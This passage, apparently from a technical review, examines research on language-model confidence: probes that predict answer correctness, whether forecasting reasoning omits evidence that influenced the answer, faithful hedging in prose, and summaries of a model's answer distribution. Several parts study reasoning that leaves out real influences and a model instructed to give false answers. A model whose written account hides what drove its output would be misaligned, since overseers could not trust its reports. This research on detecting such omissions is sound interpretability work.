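Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the model's answer would turn out to be correct, using one response to each training question. They tried all 36 layers, three ways of combining activations across tokens, and seven stopping points from the start of the reasoning to its end. The main probe reads layer 21 up to the end of the reasoning. It computes two short lists of numbers from each token's activation, multiplies them pairwise and averages the products over the text. A weighted sum of these averages gives a score z, which the probe converts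 to a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The training penalty is the logarithmic score, which is −ln p when the answer is correct and −ln(1 − p) when it is wrong. Like the Brier score, it directly rewards calibration.

The test used ten responses to each of the 302 questions.

| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.093 | 0.758 |
| Probe | 0.044 | 0.756 |

The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% but too high above 50%. Answers given a probability of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those given about 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe also had a lower ECE than the stated probabilities on separate sets of sports questions (0.064 against 0.089) and Al Jazeera questions (0.140 against 0.178). Sarfati and colleagues appear to have chosen the probe's layer and type using results on the main test set, which would make the probe look somewhat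 better than it is.

The AUROCs are practically identical, so the probe was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It improved only the scale of the probabilities. A lookup table fitted on other questions could make a similar improvement without reading activations, by replacing a stated 93% with 70% and a stated 75% with 44%. Sarfati and colleagues did not test such a correction for Eternis-Forecaster, but they did test one on competition mathematics, with a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. There, the corrected stated confidence had a slightly better ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

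In some other models, though, the probes ranked answers better than stated confidence did, which rescaling can't explain. In GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, the probe's AUROC was 0.110 higher than that of stated confidence (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149), after excluding responses in which a probability appeared partway through the reasoning. In the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage was 0.055, with an interval that included zero. The protection against leaked answers depends on when a model's training data ends, so it must be checked separately for these two models.

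Even a better ranking may reflect the question rather than the answer. Probes on Eternis-Forecaster's activations at the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76, as high as the main probe's. All ten responses to a question share the same activations at that point, so the probe's score can depend only on the question. The probe may just detect whether the articles contain a plausible answer, which another model could do by reading them. Ashuach and colleagues found that probes on a separate text-embedding model, which turns text into vectors, predicted correctness in mathematics as well as probes on the target model did, and only slightly less well on factual questions. Sarfati and colleagues have no comparable baseline for the forecasts.

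The stated probability was also a poor guide to Eternis-Forecaster's answer distribution. As Sarfati and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, the share of responses giving the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while the average stated probability stayed near 50%. This is partly expected, because temperature affects only sampling and the prompt doesn't mention it.

### Evidence missing from the written reasoning

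A forecast's written reasoning is also a report, which readers might use to find out which evidence mattered. Sarfati and colleagues tested whether this works by removing one article at a time from the prompt. For each of 354 questions, they compared the average stated probability over three responses with and without the article. They also compared the change in the reasoning's wording with its variation between repeated runs on the original prompt.

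Removing an article moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs. Across all cases, the size of the change in probability was only weakly related to the size of the change in reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.22.

The 23% may overstate how often an influential article leaves the reasoning unchanged. An average of three responses is noisy. If single stated probabilities varied with a standard deviation of ten points, two such averages would differ by more than five points over half the time even if the article had no effect. Some of the 107 cases may therefore be chance movements, which wouldn't be expected to change the reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues planned to compare the shifts with ordinary sampling variation but don't report the result. Their text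 measure could also miss a small but important edit, such as "likely" becoming "unlikely".

When false evidence was added, by contrast, the forecaster usually mentioned it. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, and mentioned the article but resisted it on 14.7%. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 12 questions (2.5%). The 2.5% is not directly comparable with the 23%, because here the article counted as mentioned if any one of three responses cited it.

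Sarfati and colleagues also propose using a probe as a "lie detector" for reasoning that omits an influence. Across both experiments, changes in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in the stated probability and went in the same direction in 84% of cases. In the 107 cases with unchanged reasoning, the directions agreed 79% of the time. The probe's estimate and the forecast therefore tend to move together, but an omission is not necessarily a lie. The method also has limited practical value in this form because it requires running both prompts, which already shows how the forecast changed.

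### Forecasts made without reasoning

To find out how much the reasoning contributes, Sarfati and colleagues gave a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, an empty reasoning section so that it had to answer at once. The immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two later sets. The stated probabilities were also similar with and without reasoning (rank correlation of 0.90 on the test set). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

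On about two thirds of questions, reasoning increased the probability of the answer that was already leading. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

The experiment shows that the model can usually reach the same answer without reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecast is largely settled before reasoning begins. The experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion, because a run with reasoning and a run without it can reach the same answer from the same articles in different ways, and on a third of the questions the answers differed.

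*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracks how answers form during reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mainly required recall, probes could predict the final answer long before a monitor reading the text could. On hard science questions, the answer took longer to emerge. Backtracking and similar moments occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed large shifts, so at least some of the written reasoning accompanied real changes in the model's state.

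### Answering at once, reasoning or retrieving

The immediate answer takes little computation, so Sarfati and colleagues use it to decide what to do next. They take the eight most probable answers the model could give without reasoning, scale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute the entropy H. Unlike semantic entropy, H counts different wordings of the same answer separately. Its highest possible value here is 2.08, when all eight answers are equally likely. Dividing the test questions into thirds by H gave these results:

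| Spread of answers | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 54% | 56% | Answer at once |
| Middle third | 35% | 39% | Reason |
| Highest third | 9% | 13% | Retrieve more articles |

Reasoning adds four points in the highest third, the same as in the middle third, although Sarfati and colleagues say it barely helps in the highest third. The better argument for retrieval there is that accuracy stays very low and the prompt rarely contains the correct answer (5% of the time, compared with 16% in the lowest third). They did not test whether retrieving more articles would help.

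They did test a small classifier that chooses between answering at once and reasoning, based on the entropy, the probability of the leading answer, its margin over the next one, and the number of different answers. It saved 30% to 47% of the generated tokens and kept accuracy within about one point of always reasoning. The saving is useful, but that accuracy is easy to achieve. Reasoning adds only 1.9 points overall, so skipping it on a random 40% of questions should lower accuracy by less than one point. The classifier did do better than both random choice and a rule based on stated confidence.

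### Whether the model knows what the probe finds

Sarfati and colleagues describe the forecaster's overconfidence as "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". Miao and Ungar likewise attribute overconfidence to a failure to read out signals already present in the model. Both claims assume that the model can use a signal that a probe can extract, but the probe learns from outcomes the model may never have seen. A researcher can estimate past rainfall from tree rings, though the tree does not use them as a record. Similarly, the link between an activation pattern and a 70% success rate may exist only in the probe's weights.

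*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a control by Hewitt and Liang (2019), who gave words random labels to see how much a probe could learn by memorising. Sarfati and colleagues ran similar controls for some of their probes. The controls scored near chance, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for those probes' results. Such controls don't show that the model uses the signal a probe reads. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, could read correctness from the activation just after the line break, but steering there had no effect on stated confidence.

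Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this difference in Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to give false answers to true-or-false questions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a model that breaks an activation into many separate features, to identify the features a truth probe relied on. Removing features that influenced both the probe and the model's answer changed up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that influenced mainly the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Yet the features that influenced mainly the probe had the larger effect on its reading, so a probe can depend heavily on features that have little influence on what the model does.

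Sarfati and colleagues changed only the prompts, which alters the text, the activations and the forecast together. To show that the forecaster uses the probe's signal, an experimenter would have to keep the question, articles and answer fixed and change the activations along the direction the probe reads. If the forecaster uses the signal, its stated probability should rise and fall with the probe's reading, and random changes of the same size should not have this effect. Removing the signal should also make the stated probability worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Miao and Ungar's steering doesn't provide this evidence because they steered along the direction for stated confidence, not the one for accuracy.

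Whether steering raises or lowers confidence also matters. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) reports steering LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that refines a whole text over several passes, along the direction of a correctness probe. Steering towards "correct" slightly lowered the probability the model gave its own answer and left accuracy unchanged. The direction was connected to the model's confidence, but the model was not using it as a straightforward estimate of correctness.

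A probe trained on correctness may also have learned to track the model's own judgement of its answers. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases where a model endorsed its wrong answer or rejected its right one. Signals fitted to correctness often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, so they followed the model's judgement rather than the truth. Researchers intervening on the forecaster would need similar cases to establish whether its probe tracks correctness or the model's judgement.

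Even if changing the internal signal changed the stated probability, that would not establish a failure of self-report. If the probability responds correctly to the signal, the model is already reporting it, perhaps on a badly calibrated scale. To establish a failure, a study would have to find a signal that guides some other behaviour, such as declining to answer or asking for more articles, but that the stated probability does not reflect. There is evidence that models act on internal confidence in this way, but Sarfati and colleagues did not test whether the forecaster acts on the signal their probe reads.

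## A model expresses doubt in ordinary prose

Most people who use a language model judge how far to trust an answer from its wording, such as "it was probably City A" or "City A, I think", rather than by asking for a percentage. To compare the model's wording with its intrinsic confidence, researchers first have to turn the wording into a number.

### From wording to a score

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define the decisiveness of a claim as the probability a reader would give to its being true, judging only from the response. A claim stated without hedging has a decisiveness near 1. In practice, a second language model estimates this probability, given instructions, some rated examples and the text to score. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, used examples in which "probably" scores 0.689,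 "about even" 0.506 and "little chance" 0.129. Such values follow human ratings of how likely these phrases sound.

To measure intrinsic confidence, Yona and colleagues sampled 20 more answers and had the judge count how many contradicted the claim. Confidence is the share of answers that did not contradict it, so "1961" and "August 1961" count as agreeing. In the treaty example, City A has a confidence of 0.6, so "Probably City A" is off by 0.09 and an unhedged "City A" is off by 0.4.

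A response can contain several claims with different amounts of doubt, so its score averages the gaps. For a response of L sentences,

F = 1 − (1 ÷ L) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose the first of two sentences sounds almost certain, with a decisiveness of 0.95, but has a confidence of 0.6. The second has a decisiveness and a confidence of 0.5. The gaps are 0.35 and 0, so F = 1 − 0.35 ÷ 2 = 0.825. A perfect match gives F = 1. Too much hedging lowers F as much as too little, and the calculation doesn't use the correct answer. The original formula averages over claims rather than sentences, which gives the same result when each sentence makes one claim.

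### Averaging within levels of confidence

Averaging F over a whole dataset would give a model a higher score for easy questions. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1 and F equals its confidence. If its confidence is 0.95 on nine questions and 0.25 on a tenth, its average F is 0.88, even though it expressed no doubt about the tenth answer, which three quarters of its samples contradict.

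Yona and colleagues therefore use a score called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort responses into ten bins by confidence, average F within each bin, and average the bins with equal weight. In this example, only two bins contain responses, and their average is 0.60. When all ten bins contain responses, a model that never hedges scores about 0.5, regardless of how many questions are easy.

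*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* puts current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7, and describes 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness is independent of its confidence. That is true of a model that always sounds certain, but not of every model that ignores its confidence. Suppose a model wrote "the odds are about even" after every answer. Its gap would be 0.45 in the highest and lowest bins, 0.05 in the middle two and 0.25 on average, giving a cMFG of 0.75. In general, a constant decisiveness d scores

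1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] ÷ 2

which runs from 0.5 for complete certainty to 0.75 for d = 0.5. A model can therefore raise its cMFG from 0.5 to 0.7 just by sounding less sure of everything. The constant reporter with a perfect ECE exploited a similar weakness. Ruling this out takes either a score clearly above 0.75 or a separate check that decisiveness rises with confidence.

Empty bins can distort the score in the other direction, because a model whose confidence stays within a narrow range can lose points for the bins it never uses (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*). If empty bins count as zero, a perfectly faithful model whose confidence is always above 0.6 scores only 0.4.

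### Faithful but badly calibrated, and the reverse

A model can be faithful but badly calibrated. Suppose it answers ten questions, gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated, and writes "certainly" before each answer. Its decisiveness and confidence are both 1, so its faithfulness score F is 1 for every answer, even if six of the ten are wrong.

In the second, all the model's samples agree with its answer on five questions, but only 40% do on the other five. The model writes "probably" every time, which the judge scores as 0.7, and seven of the ten answers are right, so its wording is perfectly calibrated on average. But the score for each answer differs from the model's confidence by 0.3, and a reader can't tell which answers the model is more confident in.

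Faithfulness and calibration are also largely separate in real models. For each of 16 models, Liu and colleagues correlated cMFG with the ECE of intrinsic confidence across datasets and prompts. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.58, and most were weak. A positive correlation means the model was more faithful where its intrinsic confidence was less well calibrated.

### Asking a model to hedge

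Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini and two GPT models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models didn't hedge at all, and their cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. When the models were asked to hedge if uncertain, the best score rose to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on one dataset, but most scores stayed below 0.6. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones without hedging. These scores exclude questions the models declined to answer, which made up about 10% when they were asked to hedge.

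Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, which covered factual questions, mathematics, science, common sense and detecting false answers. With no request to hedge, the models averaged 0.36 to 0.54. Four short requests, such as one to hedge "as a human would", worked about equally well. Choosing the best prompt for each model and dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Liu and colleagues then tried 12 strategies that were more elaborate on five models, including worked examples, personas and a second round of revision. The best average for any model was 0.66.

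They also tested methods designed to bring confidence closer to accuracy, using four models and four datasets. Temperature scaling, which rescales a model's probabilities, raised cMFG in eight of the 16 combinations and lowered it in five. Two other methods did far worse:

| Method added to a request to hedge | Range of cMFG |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51–0.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.47–0.69 |
| FaR, which has the model recall facts and reflect on them first | 0.17–0.29 |
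| SAR, which gives relevant tokens more weight when estimating uncertainty | 0.10–0.17 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that such methods can harm faithfulness. The evidence that SAR does so is weak, because SAR estimates uncertainty and doesn't itself change what a model writes. Its scores may reflect a mismatch between numerical scales rather than worse hedging. Hedges that merely ignored confidence would score at least 0.5 with every bin filled, so for scores this low, either the hedges ran opposite to confidence or empty bins pulled the scores down.

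Liu and colleagues' method, MetaFaith, changes only the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. A separate model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes these instructions. The most successful version tells the target model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives it a list of hedges with matching probabilities. Averaged over datasets, MetaFaith raised cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no request to hedge and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request, while largely preserving accuracy. Human annotators preferred its responses to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons.

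Liu and colleagues tested whether the talk of self-awareness mattered by removing it and keeping the hedges. They used PopQA, a set of questions about people and works, many of them obscure. The ranges cover instructions written by the two generator models.

| Model | Simple request | With hedges | With hedges and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
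| GPT-4o Mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The hedges account for about half of Gemini's gain and more than half of the gain in the other three models. The probabilities attached to the hedges come from the same survey that Liu and colleagues used to validate the judge, so the prompt partly teaches the model the judge's scale. Learning this scale may also help the model communicate with human readers, since the survey records how people understand the phrases. But no score in the table exceeds 0.75, so these gains could come from more moderate wording overall rather than from wording that better matches the model's confidence in each answer.

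### Whose meaning of "probably"

Any score based on decisiveness depends on the judge. Liu and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of hedges in 300 short answers. The judge and prompt they chose had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings, compared with 0.21 for the scoring set-up from Yona and colleagues. Gani and colleagues later obtained 0.88 on short answers with a newer judge, but 0.63 on longer texts. Small differences between cMFG scores from different papers may therefore come from the judges. The finding that models rarely hedge without being asked depends less on the judge, because almost any judge would rate an unhedged answer as decisive.

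Even a perfect judge would impose human meanings on the model's words. A model might use "perhaps" only when it is 90% confident, and a reader who knew this could rely on it. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They used sampling to estimate the model's confidence in every sentence containing a given hedge, and took the average as the hedge's meaning. If the average for "I think" is 0.7, then "I think" means 0.7 for that model on that dataset. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets, and treated the absence of a hedge as another marker.

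The average confidence behind a hedge on one set of questions predicted the model's confidence in new sentences using that hedge. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets. For most models, the average confidence behind a hedge also tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate. The same model's "probably" can therefore indicate more confidence on an easy subject than on a hard one.

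A small error within a dataset is weaker evidence that hedges have consistent meanings than it seems. If a model's confidence is nearly the same whichever hedge it uses, that confidence is easy to predict, but readers learn little about it from the choice of hedge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error, 0.08, but its average confidence varied very little between hedges, with a standard deviation of about 8% of the mean. For the other models, this figure ranged from 8% to 29%.

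The order of the hedges seemed more stable, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. In most models, the rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68. Without the unhedged sentences, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3-32B, although it hardly changed in Qwen3-1.7B. For many models, then, the presence of a hedge is more informative than the choice between "likely" and "possibly". Chance variation in rare hedges doesn't seem to explain the main pattern, which persisted when Liu and Cohan kept only hedges with at least 100 uses.

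They also tried a MetaFaith-style prompt on four models. In all four, the spread between the average confidences of different hedges fell by about 30% to 55%. So although this kind of prompt raises cMFG, it made the choice of hedge less informative about confidence. This adds to the suspicion that part of MetaFaith's gain comes from a general change of tone.

### Doubt in long reasoning

The confidence estimate affects the score as much as the judge does. On PopQA with no request to hedge, Liu and colleagues found a cMFG of 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B when they estimated confidence from agreement among samples. The score fell to 0.21 with the probability of the whole answer and to 0.08 with an average of stated percentages. They chose sampling partly because other estimates matched decisiveness poorly in early tests. Selecting an estimate this way is not neutral because it favours the models, though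 that makes the low scores without MetaFaith more convincing.

Gani and colleagues compared three estimates on the written reasoning of models that reason before they answer. They mainly studied QwQ-32B and an eight-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The questions covered mathematics, science, law, expert knowledge and multi-step puzzles. Gani and colleagues split each piece of reasoning at its blank lines, had a judge score the decisiveness of every step, and estimated the model's confidence in three ways:

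- DeepConf uses the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position and gives a high score when one token clearly dominates.
- RCC combines the probabilities of the written tokens with links between hidden states, and carries some confidence over from earlier steps.
- The sampling method restarts the model just before a step, draws ten continuations, and counts how many are consistent with the original step. It covers at most 20 steps per response.

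They also replaced cMFG with cMFG*, which averages only over the range of confidence a model uses. This solves the problem of empty bins but changes the baseline. A model that always sounds certain, with confidence spread between 0.6 and 1, now scores 0.8, so cMFG* values are not comparable with the earlier cMFG values.

With ordinary prompts, the smaller model's average cMFG* was 0.77 under RCC, 0.78 under DeepConf and 0.66 under sampling. QwQ-32B averaged 0.73, 0.76 and 0.67, so which model hedges more faithfully depends on the estimate. Across individual steps, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.45 with DeepConf, 0.21 with RCC and 0.16 with sampling. Two prompts adapted from the earlier work, including one in the style of MetaFaith, barely changed the average cMFG*, though the second raised the smaller model's accuracy on olympiad mathematics from 63% to 77%.

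Gani and colleagues isolated the effect of training on reasoning by comparing two ordinary models with versions of the same models trained on long reasoning texts. On graduate-level questions, the results were:

| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence (RCC) | cMFG* (RCC) | cMFG* (DeepConf) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Same, trained on reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
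| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Same, trained on reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The trained versions hesitated and corrected themselves far more often in their writing, while their estimated confidence stayed high. Gani and colleagues conclude that the training makes models sound cautious without making the caution faithful. The result clearly shows a change in style, but both confidence estimates in this comparison are based on token probabilities. A model can assign a high probability to the words "wait, that may be wrong" while being unsure of the mathematics. The sampling method would test the conclusion better, but the comparison doesn't include it.

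The scale of DeepConf is also somewhat arbitrary. Gani and colleagues divide its raw value by 8, which they chose from the range they observed, and cap the result at 1. Dividing by 10 would lower every uncapped confidence by a fifth and change F, even with the same model and text. Decisiveness is also hard to score in reasoning, which contains questions and plans as well as claims. In one of the judge's rated examples, a pair of questions has a decisiveness of 0.011. By that standard, "does 7 divide this number?" would count as extreme doubt, though it may only introduce the next calculation.

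### Training a model to hedge

If prompts mostly change a model's tone, training might tie its hedges more closely to its answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) built training examples from a model's own samples. They drew ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and measured confidence in each answer as the share of the others that did not contradict it. They then added a matching hedge, such as "likely" for a confidence between 0.55 and 0.70, "very likely" between 0.80 and 0.90, and "certain" above 0.90. In one version, a second model worked the hedge into the sentence, and in the other, a short phrase such as "It is likely" followed the answer. They trained the original model on these hedged answers. The method does not require the correct answers to the questions, and it is intended to leave the model's answer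 distribution unchanged.

| cMFG on PopQA | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Request to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, hedge after the answer | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Trained, hedge within the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The two highest scores are just above 0.75, which a model can reach by always hedging the same way, so they are better evidence than MetaFaith's scores that a model's wording follows its confidence. Tülu's score alone doesn't rule out a general change of tone. For OLMo 2 13B, most of the gain carried over to two other sets of factual questions (0.76 and 0.77), but accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across the three datasets. Decisiveness scores from the judge, GPT-5, had a rank correlation of 0.92 with manual labels, and it was right about contradictions 92% of the time.

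These results concern whether the hedges match the answer distribution, not where the hedges come from. A model could learn to hedge on questions about obscure films, so a stricter test would again compare different answers to the same question. In the treaty example, the model should call City A "likely" and City B "unlikely".

That standard also produces some odd replies. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained OLMo 2 13B names Bryan Elsley and calls it "unlikely" that he did. This may faithfully reflect how rarely the model's samples agree, but most people would put it differently. A more dangerous result is that the method trains a model to call a mistake "certain" when the model repeats it in every sample.

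## A model describes the other answers it might have given

A reader who sees "probably City A" learns that the model has some doubt, but not which other cities it might have named. "Most likely City A, but possibly B or C" is more useful to someone who wants to check the answer, if B and C really are the model's alternatives. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger et al., 2026) introduced a score for how well a text describes a model's answer distribution. The researchers, most of them at Apple, then tested whether 20 open models could describe their own answer distributions.

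### What a good summary has to contain

The score builds on an idea from statistics called sufficiency. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 20 times and wants to predict the next toss. The full record of heads and tails is no more help than the number of heads, so that number is a sufficient summary of the record. Kirchhof and colleagues apply the same standard to sampled answers. A summary is ideal if it carries as much information about the model's next answer, B, as the samples do:

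I(samples; B) = I(summary; B)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a summary based only on the samples, this is equivalent to saying that the summary and the samples lead to the same prediction:

P(B | samples) = P(B | summary)

In the treaty example, "City A" fails this test because someone who had seen the samples would expect a different city 40% of the time. "City A, B, C or D" fails too, because it leads the reader to expect a city that never appears in the model's answers.

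There are too many possible answers to compare these predictions directly, so Kirchhof and colleagues hide one word of an answer and compare predictions of that word, given the rest. They prove that if the predictions agree for every word of every possible answer, the predictions also agree for whole answers. When two answers differ in a single word, the prediction for that word fixes how probable one answer is relative to the other. Changing one word at a time can turn any answer into any other, so the word predictions fix the relative probabilities of all answers. The probabilities must add up to 1, so this determines the whole distribution. The proof requires every possible answer to have a nonzero probability.

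### Scoring a summary by its missing words

In practice, a second model acts as judge and makes the predictions. For each question, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sample 50 answers from the target model, and obtain the summary to be scored.
2. Sample another 50 answers and hide one word in one of them.
3. Have the judge predict the hidden word from the summary, then again from the first 50 answers.
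4. Measure the distance between the two predictions.
5. Repeat this for every word except common ones like "the", and average the distances.

The distance is the Wasserstein distance. It is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Kirchhof and colleagues treat all words as equally far apart, so only the amount matters, and the distance becomes half the sum of the differences:

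distance = ½ × Σ |P(word | summary) − P(word | samples)|

Suppose the hidden word is the city where the treaty was signed. From the samples, the judge gives city A 60%, city B 25% and city C 15%. From a summary, it gives them 70%, 20% and 10%. The distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10, because matching the samples would mean moving ten percentage points from A to the other two cities. A summary that led the judge to put 100% on A would have a distance of 0.40.

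Actual scores are harder to interpret. The judge tends to put nearly all its probability on one word, so Kirchhof and colleagues flatten its predictions to give synonyms some weight. They multiply the final average by 1,000, and lower scores are better. The proof establishes only what a score of zero means, and only if the judge's predictions are right.

In one worked example of what affects the score, a model was asked who received the first Nobel Prize in physics. It named Wilhelm Röntgen in four of seven samples, Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman in two, and Henri Becquerel in one.

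| Summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Röntgen only | 102 |
| Most likely Röntgen, possibly the others | 84 |
| The same, adding Röntgen's discovery of X-rays | 78 |
| Most likely Becquerel, possibly the others | 92 |

Adding the missing names raised the score most, and getting the order wrong lowered it by eight points. But the summary with the wrong order still scored higher than the one that gave only the most common answer. The X-rays also affected the score, although they are not an alternative answer. The score therefore combines whether the summary lists the right options with whether it repeats their supporting details, which a user might want to measure separately.

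The score doesn't penalise length either. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that pasting all 50 samples into the summary would probably get the best score, though few people would want to read a summary that long. They recommend reporting summary lengths alongside the scores.

### Whether the score can be trusted

Kirchhof and colleagues first checked the score on summaries of known quality. They sampled answers from Qwen2.5-7B to 3,000 factual questions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash read them and write full summaries, summaries with false facts, and accurate summaries that left out some options and details. The full summary scored better than the false one in 98.8% of cases and better than the incomplete one in 93.2%. When they asked a language model to rate how well each summary matched the samples, it rated the full summary higher than the incomplete one only 47.3% of the time. Xu and colleagues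 had used this kind of rating in 2024 to evaluate a model trained to summarise its own samples, so small improvements measured that way are doubtful.

The score was less reliable at detecting whether a summary conveyed how likely each option was. It was higher for a summary that ranked the options in words than for a plain "A or B or C" in 73% of cases, and higher for one with percentages than for the plain version in 80%. On multiple-choice questions, where one can compare the percentages in a summary directly with the sampled frequencies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the true distance for individual questions. Averaged over whole datasets, it put the types of summary in the right order. It is therefore better suited to comparing methods than to judging a single reply.

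They also showed people ten samples and two summaries, and asked which summary described the samples better. Five people judged each pair. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.690 between the score and the majority and 0.723 between individual raters. The two figures are close, but matching a majority is usually easier than matching one person, because individual disagreements partly cancel out in a majority.

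The overall figure also includes easy comparisons with false summaries, where agreement was at least 0.85. Agreement was much lower, at 0.329, when people compared a model's ordinary answer with a summary it had written after reasoning about the options, and the raters agreed only moderately with each other (0.452). Much of the main result depends on this comparison, so small differences between these two kinds of reply deserve caution.

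### Asking for alternatives or sampling them

In the main experiment, Kirchhof and colleagues compared four kinds of reply. The baseline was the model's greedy answer, the one it gives at temperature zero. They also asked the model to summarise all the possible answers, either immediately or after reasoning about them in text. Finally, they sampled answers from the model, put them in its prompt and asked it to summarise them. The table gives average scores over three sets of factual questions for five of the 16 ordinary models, along with the share of questions on which each model always gave the same answer.

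| Model | Always same answer | Greedy | Asked for options | Asked, with reasoning | Given 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7% | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking for options improved the score in only three of the 16 models, by no more than two points, and often made it worse. With 20 samples in the prompt, every model except the smallest improved on its greedy answer by four to eight points. Four models trained to reason showed the same pattern. QwQ-32B's score worsened from 96 to 105 when it reasoned about the options, and improved to 90 when it received samples.

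A greedy answer is a strong baseline because it is a good summary when the model always answers the same way. If the model's own summary adds alternatives on such questions, they lower its score. This probably explains part of Gemma's poor result, since Gemma always answered the same way on 71% of the questions. The instruction to list all possible answers may have encouraged it to add alternatives anyway. Reasoning might also change what the model would answer, so a summary written afterwards could describe a different distribution from the one used to score it.

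Small differences in score matter here because the usable range of the scale is narrow. On one subset, summaries that people wrote by hand after reading samples from Qwen2.5-72B scored 90, while the model's summaries of its own samples scored 88. Longer replies don't explain the advantage of sampling, since summaries based on 20 samples averaged 219 characters, compared with 303 for those written after reasoning.

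Sampling also took less time than one might expect. Generating 20 samples and summarizing them took 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 for a greedy answer and 2.5 for a summary with reasoning. On one dataset, going from 10 samples to 40 lowered Qwen2.5-72B's score from 84 to 82, and further samples made no difference. When the questions came with background text from Wikipedia, the models' answers varied less and the advantage shrank to between one and three points.

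About half of the sampled summaries from Qwen2.5-72B looked like ordinary answers because the samples agreed, and about 45% usually named two or three options. In the remaining 5%, the model tended to list every answer in the samples. Asked which company moved production from Malmesbury to Malaysia in 2002, it listed Smiths Aerospace first, then six others, including the correct answer, Dyson. A reader might prefer "a British technology firm, but I'm not sure which", and Kirchhof and colleagues leave open how a summary should express this much uncertainty.

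Sampling answers and summarising them produces a fairly faithful report of the answer distribution, but the model doesn't have to examine its own state to write it. Another model could summarise the same samples, as Gemini did in the validation. The summary would reflect any internal change that altered the samples, but it would describe only the model's outputs, not the computation that produces them.

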